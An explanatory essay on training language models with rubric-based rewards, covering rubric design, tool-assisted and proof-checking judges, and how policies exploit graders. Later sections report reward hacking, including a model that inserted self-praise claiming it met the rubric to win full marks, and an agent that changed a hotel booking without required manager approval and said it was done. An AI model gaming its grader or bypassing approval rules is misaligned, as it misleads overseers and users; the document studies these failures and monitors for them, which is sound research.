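*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to an agent that searches the web and writes reports, supporting every significant claim with retrieved evidence. The rubrics change with what the agent finds, so they can include facts that neither the agent nor the rubric writer had beforehand. The new knowledge then comes from the web, which makes a stronger model less essential.

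Changing the rubric also creates problems. Scores from different stages of training no longer measure the same thing, and a criterion based on a few comparisons may reflect a judge's mistake. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses the second problem by estimating how likely it is, for each criterion, that real differences among the policy's current answers outweigh the judge's noise. It drops criteria that fall below a threshold, which can make the training signal less noisy but can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. It reports more than 95% agreement between the resulting signal and human experts.

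### Prompts rewritten for grading

Some prompts are too broad for a detailed rubric. If a user asks how to be a better manager, almost any sensible advice is acceptable, and a rubric can require little beyond "gives practical suggestions". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that simply telling a model to narrow such prompts produces new ones that refer to things that don't exist, such as a report the user never attached. No answer can then satisfy the rubric, so all the answers in the group tie at zero.

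*QUBRIC* first has a stronger "teacher" model list the key points of a good answer, then uses them to turn the prompt into a specific scenario. The management question might become one about an employee who has missed three deadlines since a colleague left. It then writes criteria based on the gaps between the teacher's answer and that of the model being trained, and filters the results for what that model can learn. The trained model scored 5.5 points higher on ArenaHard than one trained only to imitate example answers.

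That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewriting the prompts and how much came from reinforcement learning with any reasonable rubric. The rubrics contain knowledge from the teacher that the policy lacks. Rewriting the prompts adds no knowledge about management. It also changes the task, so a model trained on specific scenarios may still do badly on vague questions, which people often ask.

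### Rubrics fitted to expert prose

Meta's work on machine prose shows that a plausible rubric can badly misjudge quality. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta's researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. A second model then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each both wrote and judged. The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing of models.

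The writers had to stay within about 15% of the original word count, so length was not the main reason for the preference. Adding a rubric strengthened the preference for the AI-written version. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each section in the usual way, that version scored higher every time. The criteria rewarded breadth and fluent prose and penalised deliberate omissions. Training on such a rubric would teach a model to write more of what people call AI slop.

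Meta's solution, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), assumes that the experts' text is better. The researchers pair expert passages with a model's versions and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the resulting rubrics favour the expert passages. They train the writing model on these rubrics, look for remaining differences between its text and the experts', and repeat. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to make AI research agents communicate better with people.

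In a first trial with 52 sections, the researchers revised the instructions seven times and checked the results on five papers they had held back. At first, the experts' sections scored an average of 4.2 points below the model's. They moved ahead in the fourth round and finished 2.76 points above. The trial was small, but it shows that changing the instructions can reverse a judge's preference on papers not used in the revisions.

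Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model judged the writing during training, and GPT-5.6 gave the final scores, on a scale where human writing gets 10. After two rounds, the best version's paper sections scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. On stories, the model rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the next-best frontier model at 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta partly blames the limits of the Qwen judge for this.

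The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgments. The researchers rated versions of sections from their own papers and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18. Readers of the stories preferred the trained model's version 19 times out of 20. Margins this wide are unlikely to be luck, and researchers are well qualified to judge the introductions to their own papers. On a small scale, then, writing paper sections passes the test for a trainable task.

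These judgments don't show that the model writes as well as experts, because they compared it only with its untrained version, not with the experts' originals. Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, nevertheless announced the work with "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Meta acknowledges that its learned rubrics may still be biased towards its own model.

RL-XAR rubrics capture the pattern of what experts include and leave out, which neither the policy nor the judge had been applying. Not all of that pattern is worth learning, because any consistent difference between human and machine text can become a criterion, whether or not it matters to readers. The method also can't reward writing for being better than the experts', since it treats their text as the standard.

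### When the rubric adds no knowledge

A model can also write its own rubric without drawing on a paper, an expert's text or a stronger model. Such a rubric adds no new information, but training on it can still help because models don't always use what they have learned. A model might mention the danger signs of a burn in only two out of 16 answers, yet list them every time when asked what a good answer should include. Rewarding those two answers makes it mention the signs more reliably. This training can't correct false information the model has learned. If it has learned that ice is good for burns, its rubric will include that advice, and training will make the bad advice more common.

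Even when a rubric contains new knowledge, the policy receives only a score, so it can learn that knowledge only after producing it by chance. If the policy has a 1% chance of naming the right drug, about one in 13 groups of eight answers will include it, compared with one in 12,500 if the chance is one in 100,000. Rubric training is therefore much better at making occasional good behaviour reliable than at teaching new facts. Goel and colleagues suggest giving the policy the grader's written comments as well as the score, which could pass on more information.

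Li and colleagues at Meta also tested how well an agent can write grading criteria for very hard tasks. They had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 design benchmarks of ten tasks each, with reference solutions and criteria. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark the agent designed without human direction, so there was almost nothing left to learn from it. When the agent had a detailed human specification and selected source material, Opus 5 scored 65.9 and 84.4 on the resulting benchmarks. When the agent had only a sentence of direction on the same two subjects, Opus 5 scored 83.1 and 90.7. The result without human direction is only roughly comparable, because it comes from a single run in which the agent also picked its own subject. The team expects the need for human direction to change as models improve.

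Developers of mid-sized models can get new knowledge from the leading models. The leading developers have to get it from published research, experts' finished work, or the results of searches or experiments run during training.

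## Judges that check answers with tools, references and tests

A rubric lists what a judge should look for, but the judge still has to work out whether the answer contains it. For example, if a criterion requires the cited trial to support the recommended dose, a judge that can't open the trial can only guess. Developers can reduce this guessing by giving the judge reference material, tools or tests, or by splitting one hard judgment into several easier ones. With this help, a model can be much more reliable than when it works from memory.

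### Reference material the policy never sees

The simplest aid for a judge is a text that contains the answer, which the developer gives to the judge but not to the model being trained. The judge can then compare two texts instead of solving the problem. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, a reference answer alone raised the trained model's score by about eight points.

A reference can make a model a good grader even in a subject it is weak in. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on university mathematics. The model could prove only 20.5% of the undergraduate problems and 2.2% of the doctoral ones. When it judged other models' proofs unaided, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. On the easier task of grading how well another model's analysis of a proof matched an expert's, it agreed with human assessors 96.7%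 of the time.

Experts can't write an analysis of every answer in a training run, but one collection of documents can support many questions. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues had an AI research agent work through a collection and write both the questions and the checks on the answers. Training on these tasks with a simulated search engine raised a small model's accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2%. That gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the documents helped the grader.

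Errors in a reference become errors in the reward. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes training a model to turn plain-language questions into database queries. With verified training data, the model reached 88.55% accuracy on an expert-verified test, ahead of the leading general models. The company concluded that mistakes in the standard training data had been the main obstacle to this training.

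### Access to the code

Software agents fix bugs by proposing a patch, a set of changes to a code repository. A judge given only the bug report and the patch lacks information about how the rest of the code works. Running tests would help, but somebody has to write them and set up a working copy of the software.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the code repository before writing a rubric for grading patches. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has up to 30 turns to search the code, open files and trace how the relevant parts fit together. Its rubric typically has about 20 criteria, which cover whether the patch changes only what it needs to, does what the bug report asks, avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and is likely to run correctly. GPT-5 then marks each patch against the rubric without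 running any code.

The team had two models each write 16 patches for each of 500 bugs, then used different graders to pick the best one. The table gives the percentage of bugs that the chosen patch fixed, according to hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Judge with no rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
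| Rubric written without the repository | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Rubric written with the repository | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Hidden tests (the upper limit) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

For Qwen3-32B's patches, a judge with a rubric did no better than a judge without one unless the rubric's writer could read the code. Access to the code added 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for the other model, though the 1.4 is within the experiment's margin of error. One criterion written without access was that the patch "targets code paths handling relational operators", while the equivalent written with access specified the class to change and the method to add, which a judge can check quickly.

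Most of the difficulty is in writing the rubric. Switching the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at its highest effort raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%, while having Qwen3-32B write the rubrics instead of the best models lowered it from about 54% to 43%. This suits training, because an expensive model writes one rubric per task, for about 25 cents, and a cheap model can then grade thousands of attempts.

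A criterion precise enough to name a particular method fails a patch that fixes the bug in another way. GPT-5 reviewed cases where the patch passed the hidden tests but scored poorly on the rubric. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, such as those that caught a missed root cause, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose between finished patches, and left training on them to future work.

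### Turning part of the task into a programmatic check

In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a customer asks an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the request field in the booking is still empty. A judge that reads only the conversation might pass this reply.

ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment for business agents, checks the database instead. Every attempt starts from the same fictional records. A second model plays the customer and gives details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, code compares the final records with the expected ones. An attempt fails if it makes an extra change or misses a required one, but the agent can take any route to the right result. For what the database can't show, a judge answers a narrow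 question, such as whether the reply mentions that the room is subject to availability. In the version that Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes, the agent can't see the code of the checks or the customer's private details.

Microsoft then used the pass-or-fail verdict as a training reward. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the work, the researchers chose 187 tasks that Qwen3.8-27B sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so that scores would differ within each group of attempts at a task. They trained the model on these tasks for 50 steps of GRPO, then ran it 20 times on each of 507 other tasks.

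| Result on 507 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

One task in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) was to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy doesn't allow without a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. The trained model left the booking unchanged every time.

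The model became more dependable at tasks it could already do, but it didn't learn to do additional ones. The researchers call this sharpening. They said the test covered different domains from the training tasks, but PyTorchKR found that the project's repository notes describe it as new tasks from the same domains. The results are therefore weak evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds of work. They also don't show how much better the database check is than a judge reading the transcript, because the comparison is with the untrained model.

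### Judges trained to reason before scoring

Some judges write out an assessment before they give a score, and developers can train them to do it well. If people have already marked which of two answers is better, code can check the judge's verdict against theirs. *ReasonGRM* (2025) first trains a model to predict such preferences and has it write many reasoning paths. It then selects the best ones to train on and finishes with reinforcement learning on hard cases.

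Reasoning also lets a developer improve accuracy by running the judge several times and combining the results. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduced DeepSeek-GRM, reports that the 27-billion-parameter judge had an average score of 69.9 with one run per answer, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. On one of the four benchmarks, it scored 88.5 with 32 runs, about the same as a single run of a version 25 times larger (88.4). Extra runs, like extra criteria, average out random errors but not a bias they all share. On a benchmark of whether judges prefer correct answers, the score rose only from 59.8 to 60.4.

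### Grading proofs, and grading the grader

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics by checking its final answers. This method can't grade proofs, which often have no final answer, and it rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Proof assistants such as Lean guarantee that a proof is correct if it compiles, but they only accept proofs written in a formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, then used it to train a model to write such proofs.

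The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps or errors got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The team then trained the proof grader to analyze each proof and end with a score, and rewarded it for coming close to the mathematicians' score.

This reward has a loophole. On a flawed proof, the grader could give the right score and invent the error. A proof-writing model can't learn much from a grader like that, and nobody can rely on its objections. The mathematicians therefore also scored the grader's analyses, and the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the errors in an analysis exist and justify the score. The proof grader's reward became a product:

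```
R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta
```

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout, R_score is 1 minus the distance between the model's score and the mathematicians' score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. An output with a correct score now earns nothing if its analysis includes an invented error. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied the reward, so the rise partly reflects a model doing well on the target it was trained on.

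The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. The score for the proof counts for 76% of its reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%, with these results:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accurate | 1.00 |
| Small gaps | Admits them | 0.62 |
| Small gaps | Claims perfection | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Admits it | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Claims perfection | 0 |

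The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. This encourages it to look for errors in its own work before it finishes.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to keep up. These came from grading proofs repeatedly. If one reading has a 30% chance of catching a subtle error, eight independent readings have a 94% chance of catching it. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of faulting a correct proof, eight of them will wrongly fault a third of correct proofs. The meta-verifier filters out these false alarms. Shao and colleagues labelled a proof as flawed only when enough analyses agreed on the lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed their objections, and as correct when it confirmed none. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds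 of training, and in the team's spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert opinion.

Mathematicians marked the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It searched extensively for each solution, starting from 64 proofs per problem and grading each one 64 times. The marks therefore reflect the search as well as the training, but they are better evidence than most results in this field because experts gave them.

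Later work has moved to harder mathematics, where unaided judges still perform poorly. Kong and colleagues collected 888 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs, favouring plausible ones that a model had judged inconsistently. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

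The team then trained its own grader from a 35-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 expert analyses. The reward came from gpt-oss-120b, which compared each new analysis with the expert's. The grader reads a proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It scored 82.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same held-out set. Kong and colleagues have used it to score a benchmark, but not yet to train another model.

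### What mathematics offers that medicine and strategy do not

Everything needed to check a proof is on the page or in standard textbooks. Medical advice also depends on facts about the patient that the conversation may not include, and business strategy depends on how customers and competitors will react. Having a judge read such an answer 64 times doesn't supply this missing information.

A judge can reject a proof by finding one fatal error, and the longer it searches without finding one, the more likely the proof is to be right. Searching for errors doesn't work for strategy, because a plan can be a bad idea even if every sentence in it is true, and a timid plan may have no identifiable faults.

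The meta-verifier works because confirming an error is easier than finding one. Once a grader flags a division by zero in step 7, almost anyone can check it. But if a medical judge flags that the doctor should have ordered a scan, a second judge has to weigh the same risks as the first, and specialists may disagree about the answer. In such cases, a meta-verifier adds another opinion with much the same biases.

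### Splitting up a market-research report

Suppose a maker of coffee machines asks whether it should start selling in Poland. The policy writes a report that estimates first-year sales at €32 million and recommends going ahead. A developer could divide the grading into four parts:

| Part | Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A judge opens each cited page and looks for the claim | The page doesn't contain the growth rate cited | The page itself is wrong |
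| Arithmetic | Code recalculates the totals | 1.2 million households × 8% × €240 is €23 million, not €32 million | The 8% comes from a country with different habits |
| Coverage | A judge uses an analyst's hidden list of topics | The report leaves out the largest local competitor | The analyst overlooked something too |
| Judgment | A judge assesses the recommendation | The recommendation contradicts the report's own evidence | The advice is plausible but would lose money |

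The first three checks cover many of the problems that make reports unreliable. None of them can establish whether 8% of Polish households will buy the machine, or whether the company should take the risk. More searching may turn up better evidence, but the sales haven't happened yet. The figures will arrive too late for training, and they won't show how a different strategy would have done.

This remainder matters more as training goes on. Suppose each part is worth 25 points and the policy learns to get full marks on the first three. Four reports then score 75 plus whatever the judge gives their recommendations, say 15, 16, 17 and 18. The shared 75 points cancel out under GRPO, so the best report gets an advantage of +1.34, the same as if the judge's opinion were the whole reward. The developer can then drop the judgment score, but all four reports would tie and the policy would stop learning.

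### Does this widen the range of trainable tasks?

Many failures have nothing to do with judgment, which is the best argument that these judges widen the range of tasks AI can be trained on. When Microsoft sorted the failed attempts of 12 models in ThinkingBox, only 7.9% had failed because of the final response. In the rest, the agent had failed to recover from a tool error, changed the wrong thing or never made the change. A developer could train models to avoid many such failures without grading anything subtle. Proofs are the other main example, since researchers had long considered prose proofs hard to check automatically.

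Companies are now applying the approach to work that code can't check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training on finance, law and consulting tasks, with a reward tailored to each task. The company reports an average gain of 4.1 points over the starting model on six benchmarks of professional work. This doesn't settle whether AI can be trained on these tasks, because benchmark scores aren't a blinded comparison by experts.

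However, Microsoft built its tasks so that code could check most of what mattered, which helps explain why so few failures were in the parts code couldn't check. A scaffold may also test something easier than what the user cares about. A database check can confirm that an agent followed the refund policy, but not whether an exception would have kept a good customer. A proof grader doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving. On this view, the checkable part of each job gets better while the rest still depends on the same unreliable judge.

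Scaffolding probably widens the range more for tasks whose value lies mostly in avoiding identifiable mistakes. Proofs and routine customer service are such tasks, and the evidence there favours widening. The coffee-machine report's value lies mostly in its recommendation. A developer could test whether scaffolding helps there by training on the first three checks alone, then asking blinded analysts whether they would rather base a decision on reports written before or after the training. If they chose the later reports, the task would count as trainable even though nobody had found a way to grade the recommendation.

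## How a model in training exploits its grader

A model trained against a rubric can raise its score in two ways without improving its answers. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge would help with the first problem, but even a perfect judge wouldn't fix the second. In most training runs the two are hard to tell apart. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment that measures them separately.

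### The experiment

The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, with machine-written rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, it did one run with a weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. Many developers use a weak judge because a strong one costs much more to run.

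Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel and the training judge graded the same answers by the same criteria, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging, not the rubric.

To find problems with the rubric itself, the team had the same three models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

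### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Before training, the team measured how often each judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers:

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits wrongly | Fails to credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
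| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges wrongly accept work more often than they wrongly reject it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, describes this as the usual pattern for rubric judges.

The error rates understate the problem because they are shares of all criteria, including those the judge doesn't credit. Suppose the answers meet 30 of every 100 medical criteria, close to the panel's estimate for the untrained model. The weak judge misses 6.8 of these and credits the other 23.2. It also credits 10.3 criteria that the answers don't meet, so 10.3 of its 33.5 credits, or 31%, are wrong. For the strong judge, 4.8 of 31.6 credits, or 15%, are wrong.

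To see what training does with these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject:

```
exploitation rate(t) = Σ w · N(t) · J(t) / Σ w · N(t)
```

w is a criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint t, and J(t) is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Otherwise they are 0. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the second, the rate is 30%. The measure is deliberately cautious, because a credit doesn't count as wrong if even one panel member agrees with it.

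| Run | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, and got similar results. In both cases the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies wrote better answers, according to the panel, but were no less prone to this problem.

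The rate would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements while the judge kept making occasional mistakes. That probably explains part of the increase. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. But the weak judge's score kept climbing almost to the end. Random mistakes wouldn't cause that, because they would take away about as many credits as they added.

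Results on HealthBench were similar. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. The weak judge was therefore still useful for the first 200 steps. *Rubric Dropout* found the same divergence with the newer Qwen3-8B and the same weak judge. A stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

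All of this depends on the panel being right. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, based on about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while the strong judge scored 80 in both, as high as the panel. The panel is therefore good evidence against the weak judge. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, it is much less clear which is wrong, so some of the remaining 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. A panel can also be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a small policy trained against one judge also learned to fool stronger judges not used in its training.

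### What the judge gets wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each had happened, and the team sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below apply them to advice about a burn:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises cool water and warns against ice | Cool water only |
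| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why ice is harmful | "Don't use ice", with no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Names the signs of infection | "Watch for problems as it heals" |

The judge's most common specific error, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a requirement with several parts. It did this even though the grading instructions told it to say yes only if the answer met every part.

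The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than quirks of one model. That is plausible, but a single model described every error, which may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

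In most of these errors, the grader credits an answer that is only close to correct. An answer that is roughly right on every topic can earn much of the credit that an exactly right one deserves. Training makes such answers more common because they are easier to write.

Some exploits are much cruder. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a small Qwen model learned to praise its own work in the answers it gave the judge. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that it had covered the full derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, about 75% of the model's answers contained such claims. When the researchers had the same judge regrade those answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell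 by more than half, from 0.830 to 0.404.

### Which weakness the model finds

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary run why a policy exploits one weakness and not another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) gets round this by adding a known bias. Despite the title, it doesn't repeat the Scale AI experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on this reward:

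```
reward = clean score + 0.5 · b
```

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 if not. The researchers recorded the clean score separately, so they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers. They tried four features on two kinds of task, medical questions and instruction-following, with one feature per run. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs:

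| Rewarded feature | Task | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing phrases | Medical | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| A rigid layout | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Features with a ratio near 1 spread early, probably because training rewarded them along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took much longer to spread. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the relationship between odds ratio and timing also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Exploitation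 started sooner with a larger bonus. When the feature was particular words in medical answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast, with the feature's frequency rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the rigid layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A weak policy may therefore avoid some exploits only because it can't yet carry them out.

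*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a compatible result with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges of mathematical answers. The researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced each type of bad answer by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it began with the type that had the highest product. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor. The researchers had trained the starting policy to produce these bad answers occasionally, because it almost never did so naturally.

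This may explain the model that praised its own answers. It had started by imitating answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the rubric, and such answers may refer to the rubric's requirements. A second model, trained with the same judge but prepared differently, praised its own answers in only 1.7% of cases, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading. A judge that is adequate for training one model can therefore be useless for another, even if both are the same size and answer the same questions.

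In the June 2026 study, self-praise did the most damage. Training on medical questions without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The harm didn't always show up on general benchmarks. The model that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 before training, even though its score on a strict test of instruction-following fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

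The clean score also comes from a model judge. To check it, two of the researchers themselves graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to support the main result. However, both the researchers and the judge used the rubric, so the check can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

### Warnings that don't need a stronger judge

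Running a stronger judge at every checkpoint is expensive, and the leading developers don't have one. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning signal, the self-internalization gap, computed from the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy would find each answer with and without the rubric:

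```
gap = average of [ log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric) ]
```

The logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of a word), so long answers don't count for more. The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. As the policy learns through training to do what the rubric asks without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

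This works because the policy can already do much of what the rubric asks. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical criteria, according to the panel, when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy scored at most 0.38 at any checkpoint in the weak-judge run. Training mostly has to get the model to do by default what it can already do on request, and the gap between its scores with and without the rubric measures how far that has gone.

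In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Unlike the gap, the weak judge's score gave no warning that the panel's score had peaked, since it was highest at or near the end of the run. Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers grew most with the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, yet the gap stopped closing in those runs.

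The June 2026 study tested an AI agent that reads the training logs. The agent could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the clean score. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy had learned to exploit, and searched for the point where the behaviour began to increase sharply. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, dated its start to within 20 steps on average, and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step on its own missed it in three of the six. Because all six logs contained an exploit, the test couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

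The self-internalization gap measures progress towards the answers the policy would write if it could see the rubric, so it can't detect when the rubric is leading the policy in the wrong direction. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although the answers had become worse in other ways.

### When the judge follows the rubric and the answers get worse

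For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated the answers without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7. The team repeated this on HealthBench questions:

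| Quality | Test prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The answers became more complete but worse in nearly every other way, probably because the rubrics mostly reward including things. The team had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding faults such as false statements, and 1.1% fits neither group.

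This imbalance is hard to correct because a rubric writer can list what good advice about a burn should contain, but not every piece of bad advice. The burn rubric from the earlier example deducts points for recommending ice but doesn't mention butter, so an answer could suggest spreading butter on the burn without losing points. Under a rubric like this, adding a sentence may gain points and rarely loses any, so the policy learns to keep adding sentences.

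The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and one response about a baby's fever ran to nearly 11,000. The answers met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the fault-related criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of content criteria the answers met. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. The panel's ratings don't show this distinction, because the instructions tied the factual correctness score to the number of errors. A long answer could therefore score lower than a short one with the same error rate. However, five false statements may well be worse for a patient than two, even in a longer answer.

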